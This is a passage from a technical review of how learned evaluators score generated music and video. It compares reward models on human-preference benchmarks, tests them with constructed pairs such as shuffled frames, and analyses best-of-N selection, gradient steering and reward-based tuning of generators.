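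| Evaluator | Music Arena, accuracy | CMI-Pref, accuracy | PAM, Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval-RM | 73.9% | 72.4% | 0.70 |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% | 0.66 |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% | 0.61 |
| MuQ-Eval | 67.6% | 66.0% | 0.50 |

CMI-RM's lead on CMI-Pref again reflects its training on other pairs from that set. On Music Arena, the top three are too close to rank with confidence. The comparison also tests whether MuQ-Eval works on data other than *MusicEval*, a question Zhu and colleagues had left open. Its clip-level correlation fell from 0.84 on *MusicEval* to 0.50 on PAM.

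Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of MuQ-Eval on damaged copies of good clips. It scored 99% of the copies with heavy noise lower than the originals, but only 51% of those with a large pitch change and 58% of those with a large tempo change. A whole clip played in a different key or a little faster can still be good music, so the pitch and tempo results, which they count as failures, don't show that MuQ-Eval would miss a wrong note. A clearer fault is that it scored only 39% of the copies with mild noise lower than the originals.

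*CMI-RewardBench* also tested general models. On Music Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 68.9%, both below CMI-RM. On CMI-Pref's musicality question, they scored 70.0% and 65.8%. Newer general models are now available and may do better.

### Separate scores that rise and fall together

CMI-RM scores musicality and text match separately, but the two scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.853 across clips, so they may be less help to a developer trying to improve each without sacrificing the other. People's judgements of the two are also linked. The annotators for CMI-Pref chose the same clip for musicality and text match in about 82% of votes, and they were less confident when they chose different clips.

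Part of the link may come from training. The first stage of CMI-RM's training used labels from Qwen3-Omni, whose answers to the two questions agreed on 91% of pairs, more often than people's did. *CMI-RewardBench* acknowledges that the scores are not fully separate.

MuQ-Eval shows how easily general quality can be mistaken for text match. Its text-match score had a correlation of 0.59 with experts' ratings, even though MuQ-Eval never receives the prompt, because experts tend to rate good music as matching its prompt better.

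*TuneJury* trained a new head to predict people's ratings of text match, using 913 clips that people had also rated for musicality. The two kinds of rating had a correlation of 0.716. The head's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings of text match, but only 0.31 after controlling for musicality. If an evaluator's scores for musicality and text match both rise during tuning, the music may therefore just sound better, without following the prompt any more closely.

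### When new generators appear

The Music Arena votes used for TuneJury end in January 2026. On 799 votes from February and March, TuneJury's accuracy was 53.7%, little better than guessing, and CMI-RM's fell to 56.1%. TuneJury's accuracy recovered to 64.0% on 397 votes from April, still about eight points below its result on votes from before February.

Four of the 11 generators in the February and March votes were new to TuneJury, and it consistently overrated one of them, ACE-Step. When people preferred the other clip to one from ACE-Step, TuneJury ranked the ACE-Step clip higher 73.6% of the time. It also underrated MusicGen medium, which was in its training data, so unfamiliar generators don't fully explain the disagreement. The comparisons may also have become harder. In April, 35% of the votes had no winner because the user called a tie or judged both clips bad.

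The researchers' remedy, anchor calibration, leaves TuneJury as it is and subtracts a correction β for each generator:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left[(s_A-\beta_A)-(s_B-\beta_B)\right]}}$$

Each generator's score correction, β, is set to 0 for one familiar generator and fitted to a few recent human votes for the others. Suppose a clip from a new generator scores 1.0 and one from the familiar generator scores 0.6. Without a correction, TuneJury predicts that people will prefer the new generator's clip 60% of the time. If the votes show that the new generator's scores are 0.7 too high, its clip's score drops to 0.3 and the prediction falls to 43%.

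Calibrating TuneJury with ten votes raised its accuracy from about 55% to 57% on the February and March pairs used for this test. Retraining it took 250 votes to reach the same 57%, hence the claim that calibration needs about 25 times less data. However, 57% is a low target, and retraining had barely helped. Calibration with 100 votes gained about five points, but accuracy was still far below the 72% on earlier votes.

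The corrections also failed to carry over to the next month. Corrections fitted to 30 votes from February and March lowered accuracy on April's votes from 64.0% to 61.1%. Accuracy returned to its starting level only when the corrections were fitted to all 598 available votes. Corrections fitted to April's own votes didn't help either.

Calibration also doesn't help compare clips from the same generator, as best-of-N selection and tuning do. Those clips share the same β, which cancels out and leaves their order unchanged. The corrections can improve comparisons between generators by adding recent voters' opinions of each generator, but they don't make TuneJury more accurate at scoring individual clips.

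### How far evaluators close the gap

For scoring individual clips, trained evaluators clearly improve on FVD and FAD, which normally can't do this, but they improve less on other automatic scores. The PAM score, which prompts a pretrained audio-language model and uses no human ratings, matched 63% of Music Arena votes according to *CMI-RewardBench* and 67% according to *TuneJury*. The best trained evaluators matched about 74%.

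An evaluator can agree with people about as often as a second person does when the generators are like those in its training data. Annotators who repeated the 500 comparisons in the CMI-Pref test matched the original choices on musicality 75.2% of the time, and CMI-RM matched those choices 78.2% of the time. TuneJury's results from early 2026 show that such agreement can fall quickly when the generators change. On close pairs, the WorldRewardBench judge did no better than guessing, and neither did TuneJury, even on familiar generators.

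The published figures look much better at the system level. When TuneJury's scores are averaged for each generator, the resulting ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with listeners' ranking on MusicPrefs. The published ranks give 0.64 for MAD and 0.04 for FAD. On the ETH Zurich survey, TuneJury's correlation is 0.98. But TuneJury had trained on other votes about the same generators, so it had already learned which ones listeners preferred, an advantage MAD and FAD did not have.

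PAM provides a fairer test because TuneJury did not train on it. TuneJury ranked PAM's four generators in the same order as people did, but it put the real recordings third of five, while people put them first. Four generators are too few to settle whether evaluators now rank systems as people do, and two of the four were versions of MusicGen, a family represented in TuneJury's training data.

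## Testing and training video evaluators on one property at a time

Like TuneJury, video evaluators can score well by learning which generators people prefer, because human comparisons usually pair videos from different generators. Some researchers now build pairs of videos that differ in one known way, so an evaluator has to detect that difference to pick the winner.

### What an ordinary pair can hide

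In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built VideoReward's training data from 108,000 videos, which 12 generators made from 16,000 prompts. They arranged the videos into 182,000 pairs, each combining the output of two different generators. Annotators chose a winner separately for each of the three properties that VideoReward scores. But a generator with sharper pictures may well have smoother motion too, so an evaluator could get many motion labels right by judging sharpness.

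People also find it hard to judge one property in isolation. For *IsoVRBench*, raters compared original videos with copies in which software had regenerated the motion between fixed frames. When asked about visual quality, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs for which they chose a winner. When they saw matching single frames instead, they preferred the original in none of 17 pairs. The copies' worse motion had apparently lowered the raters' opinion of their visual quality.

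The researchers then measured how well the generators' names alone predict people's choices. For each pair of videos, their predictor picks the generator that wins more often against the other in a separate part of the data. The table compares the predictor's accuracy with the evaluators' on the same pairs, leaving out ties.

| Benchmark | Generators | Names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
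|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

The predictor has the advantage of learning from each benchmark's own labels, so these figures don't prove that evaluators recognise generators. But they mean an accuracy of 74% on such a benchmark is no evidence that an evaluator can detect bad motion or any other particular fault. On GenAI-Bench, the two best evaluators beat the predictor by more than six points, so they probably respond to something besides the generator.

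*IsoVRBench* argues that VideoReward does use the shortcut. On VBench-2.0, VideoReward overrated Kling and CogVideo, which the paper says were among the generators in its training data, and underrated Sora and HunyuanVideo, which were not. However, Liu and colleagues list Kling but not CogVideo in the training set. By their list, VideoReward also overrated a generator it wasn't trained on, which leaves little evidence of the pattern.

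### Pairs with a known answer

Each test in *IsoVRBench* has four steps:

1. A large version of the video generator Wan makes a video from a prompt.
2. Software changes one property, either by editing the finished video or by generating it again with one setting changed.
3. The original counts as the better video on that property, so nobody has to label the pair.
4. The evaluator scores both videos, and it is right if the original scores higher.

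A change is useful only if viewers can notice it, it leaves other properties alone, and the result could pass for a generator's mistake. To check the first condition, the researchers showed people 45 pairs for each of eight changes, mixed with pairs of identical videos. Raters recognised all 64 identical pairs as ties. The table gives accuracy for people, for VideoReward, for the best reward model on each change, and for GPT-4.1, a general model prompted as a judge. Each automatic evaluator scored 1,000 pairs per change.

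| Change | Property | People | VideoReward | Best of nine | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the video into six segments and shuffle them | Motion | 100% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 58.9% |
| Keep 8 to 12 frames and hold each until the next | Motion | 93% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 64.7% |
| Regenerate the motion between 8 or 12 kept frames | Motion | 100% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 57.5% |
| Change one detail in the prompt, but judge by the original prompt | Match with prompt | 98% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 71.4% |
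| Remove noise in 8 steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 77.1% |
| Have a smaller generator continue from the first frame | Overall | 98% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| Use the smaller generator for the whole video | Overall | 98% | 77.9% | 89.6% | 85.5% |
| Use the smallest generator for the whole video | Overall | 100% | 64.9% | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Average | | 96.4% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 70.1% |

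The last three changes swap the generator and so alter several properties at once. The researchers included them because they resemble ordinary comparison pairs.

The test's difficulty depends on the strength of the change. Excluding ties, the best reward model's accuracy fell from 83.4% with 8 noise-removal steps to 69.2% with 16. Accuracy on constructed pairs therefore means little without a human score on pairs with changes of the same strength.

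### Evaluators that miss the order of frames

The gap between people and evaluators is widest on shuffled videos. Both versions contain the same frames, and people chose the original in all 45 pairs. VideoReward's accuracy was 60.8%, and six of the nine reward models scored 50% or lower. Some of these low figures are partly due to ties, which count as errors. The reward model LiFT, for example, gives both videos the same score in 61% of pairs across the benchmark. When ties are excluded, four of the nine models are still below 50%, and the best reaches only 61.0%.

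People did have favourable conditions. The researchers shuffled only the 1,000 originals with the most motion, because reordering a nearly still video changes little.

An evaluator that samples only a few frames might miss the change, so the researchers varied the number from four to 48, or to the model's limit if that was lower. VideoReward's accuracy on shuffled videos rose from about 49% with four frames to 66.1% at best, the highest of any model. The two general judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, each lost more than six points. Across all 11 models, going from four frames to the maximum raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5 points on shuffled videos and 4.4 on videos with held frames. Held frames are easier to detect because neighbouring frames are identical, whereas detecting a shuffle requires relating frames that are further apart.

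Existing benchmarks reveal little of this weakness. *IsoVRBench* found Spearman correlations of only −0.15 to 0.37 between the reward models' accuracy on shuffled videos and their results on five benchmarks. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but VideoReward, the best model on shuffled videos, came last on VBench-2.0. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine models in the same order as the test in which the smaller generator makes the whole video, so it seems to measure mainly whether an evaluator can tell a strong generator from a weak one. VideoGen-RewardBench does reflect one aspect of motion, since its ranking correlates at 0.73 with accuracy on held frames.

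Newer general models may do much better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Zhu and colleagues, whose study included the sleeping baby, edited the code for 50 animations so that the requested event no longer happened. An arrow missed its target, an actor froze, or the action ran backwards. GPT-6.1 Sol received eight frames per video and scored every edited version below its original, including the ten that ran backwards. These animations are simpler than *IsoVRBench*'s videos, and the prompt described what should happen, so Sol could check the order of events against the text. No one has published Sol's accuracy on shuffled realistic footage.

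The same study shows that constructed pairs can reveal weaknesses in an evaluator that ordinary tests miss. When Sol received one frame instead of eight, its agreement with people's verdicts on ordinary videos fell only from 92.7% to 91.1%, but the share of backwards-video pairs in which it accepted the original and rejected the edit fell from 100% to zero. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with people slightly more often than Sol did on ordinary videos, but ranked only 46 of the 50 constructed pairs correctly.

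Zhu and colleagues also tested whether judges ignore a change that shouldn't matter. They shifted the colours in ten videos without affecting the requested event, and Sol accepted both the original and the shifted version in nine pairs. VBench's action score accepted both in all ten, but it also accepted every video whose edit had removed a necessary contact, such as a ball being hit. The two tests are informative only together, because a judge that accepts every video would pass the colour test.

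*SLVMEval* finds a similar weakness on long videos. It pairs real videos averaging 19 minutes with copies in which five clips were damaged in one of ten ways. Crowd workers kept only the pairs in which the damage was clear, and people then identified the better video 84.7% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the type of damage. GPT-5 was right 98.9% of the time when backgrounds had been replaced, more often than people were, but only 50.3% of the time when clips were out of order, compared with 86.6% for people.

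GPT-5 did even worse on frozen clips, at 35.3% compared with 95.9% for people, but the test was nearly impossible because GPT-5 saw so few frames. To fit a long video into the model's input, the software supplied only the middle frame of each clip that the software detected. The researchers had frozen clips by repeating their middle frame, so the two versions would have looked almost the same. A low score on constructed pairs can therefore result from how frames were sampled, even if the model could recognise the fault.

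### Training an evaluator on constructed pairs

Since the way a pair is constructed determines its label, researchers can make as many training pairs as their computing power allows. *GT-SVJ* (Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) trains its evaluator on constructed examples before human ratings. The evaluator starts from the video generator CogVideoX, on the reasoning that a network trained to produce motion should represent it better than a vision-language model does. It first learns to distinguish about 20,000 real videos from 30,000 generated ones and from copies with shuffled frames, repeated frames, added noise or exchanged segments. It then learns from 30,400 videos rated by people.

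The first stage raised agreement with people on GenAI-Bench from 59.1% to 75.2%, excluding ties, and by four to five points on two other benchmarks. On VideoReward's own benchmark, the evaluator reached 68.6%, below VideoReward's 73.6%. The damaged copies account for only part of the first stage's gain, about two to three points in a separate test. Without them, training soon stalled because the network could distinguish real videos from generated ones by superficial differences.

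*IsoVRBench* tests whether constructed pairs can replace human comparisons altogether. The researchers made 160,000 training pairs, 20,000 for each change, and trained two evaluators with VideoReward's design. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from the same general model as VideoReward and learns only from constructed pairs. IsoVRM-VR starts from the finished VideoReward, which has already learned from human comparisons, and then learns from constructed pairs. The table gives their agreement with people on four benchmarks. The VBench-2.0 column covers more of that benchmark's pairs than the earlier table did.

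| Evaluator | Training pairs | VideoGen-RewardBench (20,997 pairs) | GenAI-Bench (1,270) | VBench-2.0 (11,029) | MJ-Bench-Video (116) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | Human | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | Constructed | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| IsoVRM-VR | Both | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2 was trained without any human comparisons of videos, yet it comes close to VideoReward. It trails on three of the four benchmarks, but by only six pairs on MJ-Bench-Video. Leaving out the pairs with a different generator lowered its accuracy by less than two points on each of the three benchmarks reported, so its performance does not come mainly from learning to recognise weak generators.

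Adding constructed pairs to human data improved results on VBench-2.0 by 7.2 points. It made no difference on VideoGen-RewardBench, and on GenAI-Bench the combined evaluator scored 1.7 points lower than VideoReward.

### Generators tuned with these evaluators

The researchers then used each evaluator as the reward for tuning a smaller version of Wan with GRPO. Raters compared the three tuned generators' videos in pairs for each of 80 new prompts, and the researchers repeated the whole process three times. The generator tuned with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, the one tuned with IsoVRM-VR 51.2%, and the one tuned with VideoReward 43.3%.

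The result favours constructed pairs, but not decisively. In direct comparisons with the VideoReward version, the other two won 56.2% and 57.1% of the time. Detecting a win rate of 56% reliably takes about 500 independent comparisons, but each of these figures comes from 240 judgements, three for each of 80 pairs. These comparisons also had the low Fleiss' κ of 0.18. Carelessness probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because people's choices were consistent within each round, although the order of preference differed between rounds. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A for only 2% of prompts, compared with the 25% that random choices would give.

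The human study also left out the untuned generator, so the evidence that tuning helped comes from VBench-2.0. The untuned generator scored 47.3, and the versions tuned with VideoReward, IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR scored 49.0, 49.8 and 51.5. The advantage of constructed pairs comes largely from one of the 18 attributes, whether objects keep their shape as the camera moves. VideoReward's version scored 33.4 on it and the other two scored about 70. Without that attribute, the averages would be 49.9 for VideoReward's version, 48.6 for IsoVRM-Q2's and 50.4 for IsoVRM-VR's.

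Training on shuffled videos did not teach the generators to put events in the right order. On VBench-2.0's test of whether movements follow the requested order, the untuned generator scored 19.9, and the versions tuned with IsoVRM-Q2 and IsoVRM-VR scored 17.7 and 13.8.

Constructed pairs can also tune a generator directly, without an evaluator. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, used real videos as the preferred examples for DPO and edited copies as the rejected ones. The edits reversed or shuffled frames, blurred them, shifted their colours or added noise. This avoids having to generate training videos, which took about nine minutes per high-resolution video with CogVideoX. Thirty people rated the motion of the tuned generator at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for the original. Ordinary training on the real videos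 alone reached 2.92, so the rejected copies seem to have helped. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits imitate generators' mistakes imperfectly.

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) gets realistic mistakes by having the generator make both videos. It adds different random noise to two copies of a real video, and the generator then removes the noise. With the right amount of noise, both results keep the original's movement but differ in details, such as whether a limb is distorted. People still choose the winner, but they can't favour a video because it moves less, as they often do with ordinary pairs.

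However, tuning on such similar pairs gave worse visual quality and a weaker match with the prompt than tuning on ordinary pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety. To address it, they collect a separate choice for each short segment, typically one second long. In more than 60% of pairs, each version was better in at least one segment, so a single label for the whole video would often have rewarded some of the worse segments.

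### Faults that nobody has constructed

The two evaluators from *IsoVRBench* averaged about 96% on its test pairs, level with people. The test used new prompts but the same eight changes as the training data. IsoVRM-VR was right on 89.5% of shuffled videos, compared with 60.8% for VideoReward, but this advantage barely carried over to other tests of timing. On TempCompass, where a model has to choose the caption that fits a video, it scored 69.7% to VideoReward's 69.5%. On TemporalBench, a stricter test of the same kind, it scored 18.4% to VideoReward's 21.3%. Matching videos to text is a different task, but a general ability to recognize order should have helped.

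An evaluator may also learn to detect traces of how the flawed videos were made. Both evaluators identified at least 99% of the videos made with fewer steps, while people agreed with the intended answer only 84% of the time. The evaluators may be responding to details that viewers don't notice or don't mind. If so, tuning a generator on their scores could remove those details without making its videos look any better.

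Results on constructed faults also failed to carry over for FAD with CLAP features, tested on damaged music, and for Gen3DEval, tested on 3D objects with added surface flaws.

Many qualities are hard to vary on their own. Software can make a video stutter, but no simple edit makes a scene dull or a performance unconvincing while leaving everything else alone. Because each pair isolates one fault, the pairs also don't show how much one fault matters compared with another. When the *IsoVRBench* researchers tuned their generators, they had to choose the weights themselves, and gave the match with the prompt twice the weight of visual quality or motion. To learn whether viewers would accept rougher motion in exchange for a closer match, developers still need people to compare videos that differ in both.

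## Selecting and steering outputs with an imperfect verifier

An evaluator used as a verifier often disagrees with people, and that limits how much a developer gains by generating more candidates.

### What best-of-N selection gains

Take all the outputs a generator might make for one prompt, and measure both their quality *Q* and their score *S* in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

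$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,U$$

where *U* is the part of quality that the score misses. *U* averages zero and is independent of *S*, so picking the output with the highest score does nothing for it. The expected quality of the pick is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{pick}}] = \rho\, m_N$$

where *m<sub>N</sub>* is the expected highest value among *N* standard normal draws. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, state the same result as a ratio: selection recovers a share ρ of what a perfect verifier would gain, whatever the number of candidates. The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations of quality.

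| Correlation ρ | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

Picking from 16 candidates with ρ = 0.3 gains 0.53, slightly less than picking from two with a perfect verifier. The verifier's pick from 16 beats a new output from the same generator 94% of the time if the verifier is perfect, but only about 65% if ρ is 0.3. A better verifier can save a lot of computation, since four candidates with ρ = 0.59 gain about as much as 32 with ρ = 0.3.

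### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Papers usually report pairwise accuracy instead of ρ. Under the same assumption, the differences in score and in quality between two outputs are also jointly normal with correlation ρ, and the chance that they have the same sign is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, and 70% to about 0.59.

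Because the human labels are noisy, this conversion underestimates the verifier. Suppose each person's judgement is a shared sense of quality plus personal noise, and two people agree on 75% of pairs, about the rate among CMI-Pref's annotators. Their judgements then correlate at 0.71, and each correlates with the shared quality at the square root of that, 0.84. A verifier that matches individual choices 70% of the time has a ρ of 0.59 with one person's judgement, so its ρ with the shared quality would be 0.59/0.84, or 0.70.

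Converting pairwise accuracy to ρ can give a value far too high for best-of-N selection if the accuracy was measured on pairs from different generators. On VideoGen-RewardBench, guessing the preferred video from the generators' names alone is 77.4% accurate, which converts to a ρ of 0.76. In best-of-N selection, all the candidates come from the same generator, so this method's ρ is zero.

The formula also assumes that the score is equally reliable for all outputs. Suppose instead that the verifier is 70% accurate on ordinary outputs, but one output in 20 has a fault that always earns it the top score, although its quality is two standard deviations below the ordinary average. With four candidates, the picks average 0.12 standard deviations above an ordinary output, compared with 0.61 without the faulty outputs. With 16, there is a 56% chance that at least one candidate is faulty, and the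 picks average 0.66 below an ordinary output. The verifier's accuracy over all pairs would still be about 64%, from which the formula predicts a gain of about 0.7 with 16 candidates. Rare errors that hardly affect a benchmark can therefore ruin selection when there are enough candidates.

### Up to 32 candidates from four music generators

*TuneJury* tests its evaluator as a verifier on 100 instrumental music prompts. Four generators each made 32 clips per prompt, 12,800 in all, and the evaluator picked the best of the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The table compares a single clip with the best of 32. The three distances compare the 100 picks with 706 real recordings.

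| Generator | Reward | FAD, CLAP features | FAD, MERT features | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen medium | 0.31 → 1.33 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 3.88 → 4.60 | 1.35 → 1.22 |
| MusicGen large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 3.91 → 4.74 | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| AudioLDM 2 | −0.82 → 0.43 | 0.76 → 0.67 | 7.56 → 4.99 | 2.28 → 1.25 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 Turbo | −0.75 → 1.21 | 0.73 → 0.58 | 6.36 → 3.88 | 4.96 → 2.83 |

The rise in reward is not evidence that the music improved, because the highest score among 32 clips can't be lower than the highest among the first 16. For MusicGen medium, picking the highest of N random scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.49 would give average rewards within about 0.02 of the actual ones at all six values of N.

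The three distances gave conflicting results on whether the music improved. All three fell for AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step, which started with low rewards. For the two MusicGen models, FAD with MERT features rose by about a fifth, while the other two distances fell slightly or barely moved. The results also depend on how many candidates the test uses. With four candidates, MAD had risen from 1.35 to 1.97 for MusicGen medium and from 0.77 to 1.30 for MusicGen large, while FAD with CLAP features had improved for both.

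MAD also went back up for AudioLDM 2, from 0.84 with eight candidates to 1.25 with 32. The selected clips had become more varied, so the verifier was not just choosing the same kind of clip each time. *TuneJury* concludes that the selected clips had become less like the reference recordings. But each distance comes from only 100 clips, so some of these changes may be noise.

Even full agreement among the three distances would be weak evidence, because they use CLAP and MERT, the same two networks the evaluator uses. A quirk of those networks could both raise the reward and shrink the distances.

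The last 16 candidates probably added little. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 32 raised the average reward by 0.06 to 0.14. Half the time, the best of 32 is already among the first 16, so when a later clip won, it scored an average of about 0.12 to 0.29 higher than the best of the first 16. On test pairs with margins in that range, the evaluator picked the clip people preferred 46% to 66% of the time. Those pairs mostly came from different generators, so its accuracy within one generator could be even lower. No listeners compared the selected clips with ordinary ones.

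### Listeners' verdict on selected music

*CMI-RewardBench* includes a listening test. MusicGen small and Stable Audio Open Small each made ten clips per prompt, and CMI-RM picked the clip with the highest average score for musicality and text match, out of either three or ten. For 50 prompts, people compared these picks with an unselected clip and a real recording.

For MusicGen small, listeners preferred the best of ten clips to the best of three (p = 0.016), but their preference for the best of three over a single clip was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). For Stable Audio Open Small, neither difference was significant. The one-sided p-value for ten against three was 0.89, so if anything listeners leaned towards the best of three. They also preferred real recordings to the model's best-of-ten clips (p = 0.003).

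*CMI-RewardBench* describes this as saturation, but the test was too small to establish it. With at most 50 comparisons per pairing, it could reliably detect only win rates of about 70% or more. Four tests compared one step with the next, so a single p-value of 0.016 isn't strong evidence of a gain either.

Scores from SongEval's evaluator, which was not used for selection, show a similar result. For MusicGen small, the musicality score rose by 0.070 from one candidate to three and by another 0.060 from three to ten, close to the pattern for draws from a normal distribution. For Stable Audio Open Small, the gains were only 0.023 and 0.012. *TuneJury* attributes its own lack of saturation partly to larger generators with more varied outputs. The main reason, however, is that it tracked the same reward it used for selection, while *CMI-RewardBench* used listeners and other evaluators.

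### Selecting videos

Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from choosing among several generated videos the verifier VideoReward recovers. They used 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that scores how well a generated continuation of a filmed scene matches what really happened. A single video from the generator Wan2.2-5B scored 25.1 on average. A perfect verifier would have raised that to 35.1 with four candidates and 44.3 with 16, nearly doubling the gain. VideoReward's picks scored 25.8 and 25.2, so it captured almost none of the gain in either case.

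VideoReward was trained to predict what people prefer, not to judge physics, which partly explains the mismatch. Across the verifiers in the study, those whose scores correlated better with the physics score recovered more, and this correlation accounted for 63% of the variation in how much they recovered.

Picking the candidate with the least motion is a much cruder rule than using VideoReward, but it easily did better, scoring 30.3 with four candidates and 31.9 with 16. Physics-IQ's score is also automatic and may itself favour stillness, as several of VBench's scores do, so this result doesn't show that stiller videos have better physics. The rule's share of the possible gain also fell from 52% with four candidates to 35% with 16, although under the normal model it should stay constant.

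Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, add human judgements. They generated short videos with sound and used two verifiers: VideoReward's score for the match with the prompt, and JavisScore, which measures whether sound and picture are synchronised. They tried best-of-N and EvoSearch, which scores candidates while the generator is still removing noise, copies the best ones with small random changes and drops the worst. The table gives averages for the generator JavisDiT, with five candidates per prompt. VQAScore also measures the match with the prompt, but they did not use it to select candidates.

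| Method and verifier | VideoReward | VQAScore | JavisScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | −0.478 | 0.852 | 0.161 |
| Best of 5, VideoReward | −0.040 | 0.892 | 0.164 |
| Best of 5, JavisScore | −0.463 | 0.865 | 0.224 |
| Best of 5, both | −0.106 | 0.889 | 0.201 |
| EvoSearch, VideoReward | 0.033 | 0.892 | 0.161 |
| EvoSearch, JavisScore | −0.501 | 0.841 | 0.240 |
| EvoSearch, both | −0.037 | 0.891 | 0.210 |

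Each verifier mostly improves its own measure, which Jung and colleagues call verifier hacking. That term seems too harsh for best-of-five, since VQAScore also rose and nothing got worse. EvoSearch, the stronger search, does show signs of hacking. It raised VideoReward's score more than best-of-five did, but VQAScore stayed at 0.892. With JavisScore as the verifier, EvoSearch lowered both measures of prompt match below those of unselected videos.

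Sixteen people each judged 20 sets of videos, comparing no selection, VideoReward alone and both verifiers together. They preferred the videos chosen with both verifiers more often on match with the text, match between sound and picture, and overall quality. This supports using both verifiers over VideoReward alone, but the study did not test JavisScore alone, which might have done as well.

Adding verifiers doesn't automatically help. When Jung and colleagues used four, three of which measured sound in some way, the gains shifted towards sound and the match between video and prompt improved less. Results for images are more encouraging. In *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026), using any one of eight verifiers gave the best result on that verifier's own measure, but combining all eight gave the best average rank.

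Search can also save computation by not finishing every candidate. *LatSearch* (2026) scores videos while they are still partly noise and uses the scores to guide the search. It raised the VBench-2.0 average by 3.35% using 2.13 times the computation needed to generate a single video, though that average is also an automatic score.

### Steering by gradient

Best-of-N can only return outputs that the generator would have made anyway. A developer can instead change the random noise from which a generator starts. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, introduced this method for music:

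1. The generator turns the initial noise *z* into a finished clip *G*(*z*).
2. A scoring function *r* rates the clip.
3. The software works backwards through the scoring function and every noise-removal step to find how each number in *z* should change to raise the score.
4. It changes *z* slightly in that direction, and the process starts again with the new noise.

With a step size η, the simplest version of the update is

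$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, r(G(z))$$

Working backwards normally requires keeping every intermediate result in memory, and this quickly becomes impossible. DITTO stores only the noisy clip after each step and recalculates the rest when needed, so the network runs about twice as many times.

Novack and colleagues mostly steered towards definite targets, such as a given melody or loudness curve, so steering has nothing more to improve once the clip matches the target. A preference score has no end point, so the software can keep raising it after the music has stopped improving. Following the gradient also pushes the clip directly towards whatever the evaluator overrates, whereas random candidates contain such faults only by chance.

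*TuneJury* applied the method to two generators, with its evaluator as the scoring function and five rounds of changes per clip.

| Generator | Reward | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

TangoFlux's clips moved closer to the reference recordings and matched their prompts better. Stable Audio Open Small's clips moved away from the recordings and matched their prompts slightly worse, although their reward rose. *TuneJury* attributes the difference to the models' starting points. TangoFlux's clips initially scored so low that almost any change towards ordinary music helped, while Stable Audio Open Small had less room to improve, and its higher reward came with drift away from the recordings.

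The explanation is plausible, but two generators are too few to confirm it. The evidence of drift comes from only 30 clips, and *TuneJury* warns that even the direction of the change in MAD depends on the version of the sampling software. The improvement on TangoFlux may not be audible, because the gradient passes through CLAP and MERT, the same networks that supply the CLAP score and the features for MAD. Again, no listening test compared the clips before and after steering.

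## Tuning a generator on an imperfect reward

Tuning changes the generator's weights, so an error in the score can affect everything the generator makes afterwards. If a developer uses the score just to select or steer outputs, the generator stays the same and the error affects only those outputs.

### The objective and its optimum

Most tuning methods trade a higher reward against staying close to the original generator. For a given prompt, let π<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the probability that the original generator makes output *x*, and π(*x*) the probability after tuning. The objective to maximise is

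$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[r(x)\right]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward *r*, and the second is a penalty with strength β. The Kullback-Leibler divergence *D* is the average of ln(π(*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*x*)) over the tuned generator's outputs. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the generator produces more outputs that were rare before tuning. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, call this penalty the most prominent defence against reward hacking. *KVPO* (2026), a method for tuning video generators, uses it.

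One generator maximises the objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

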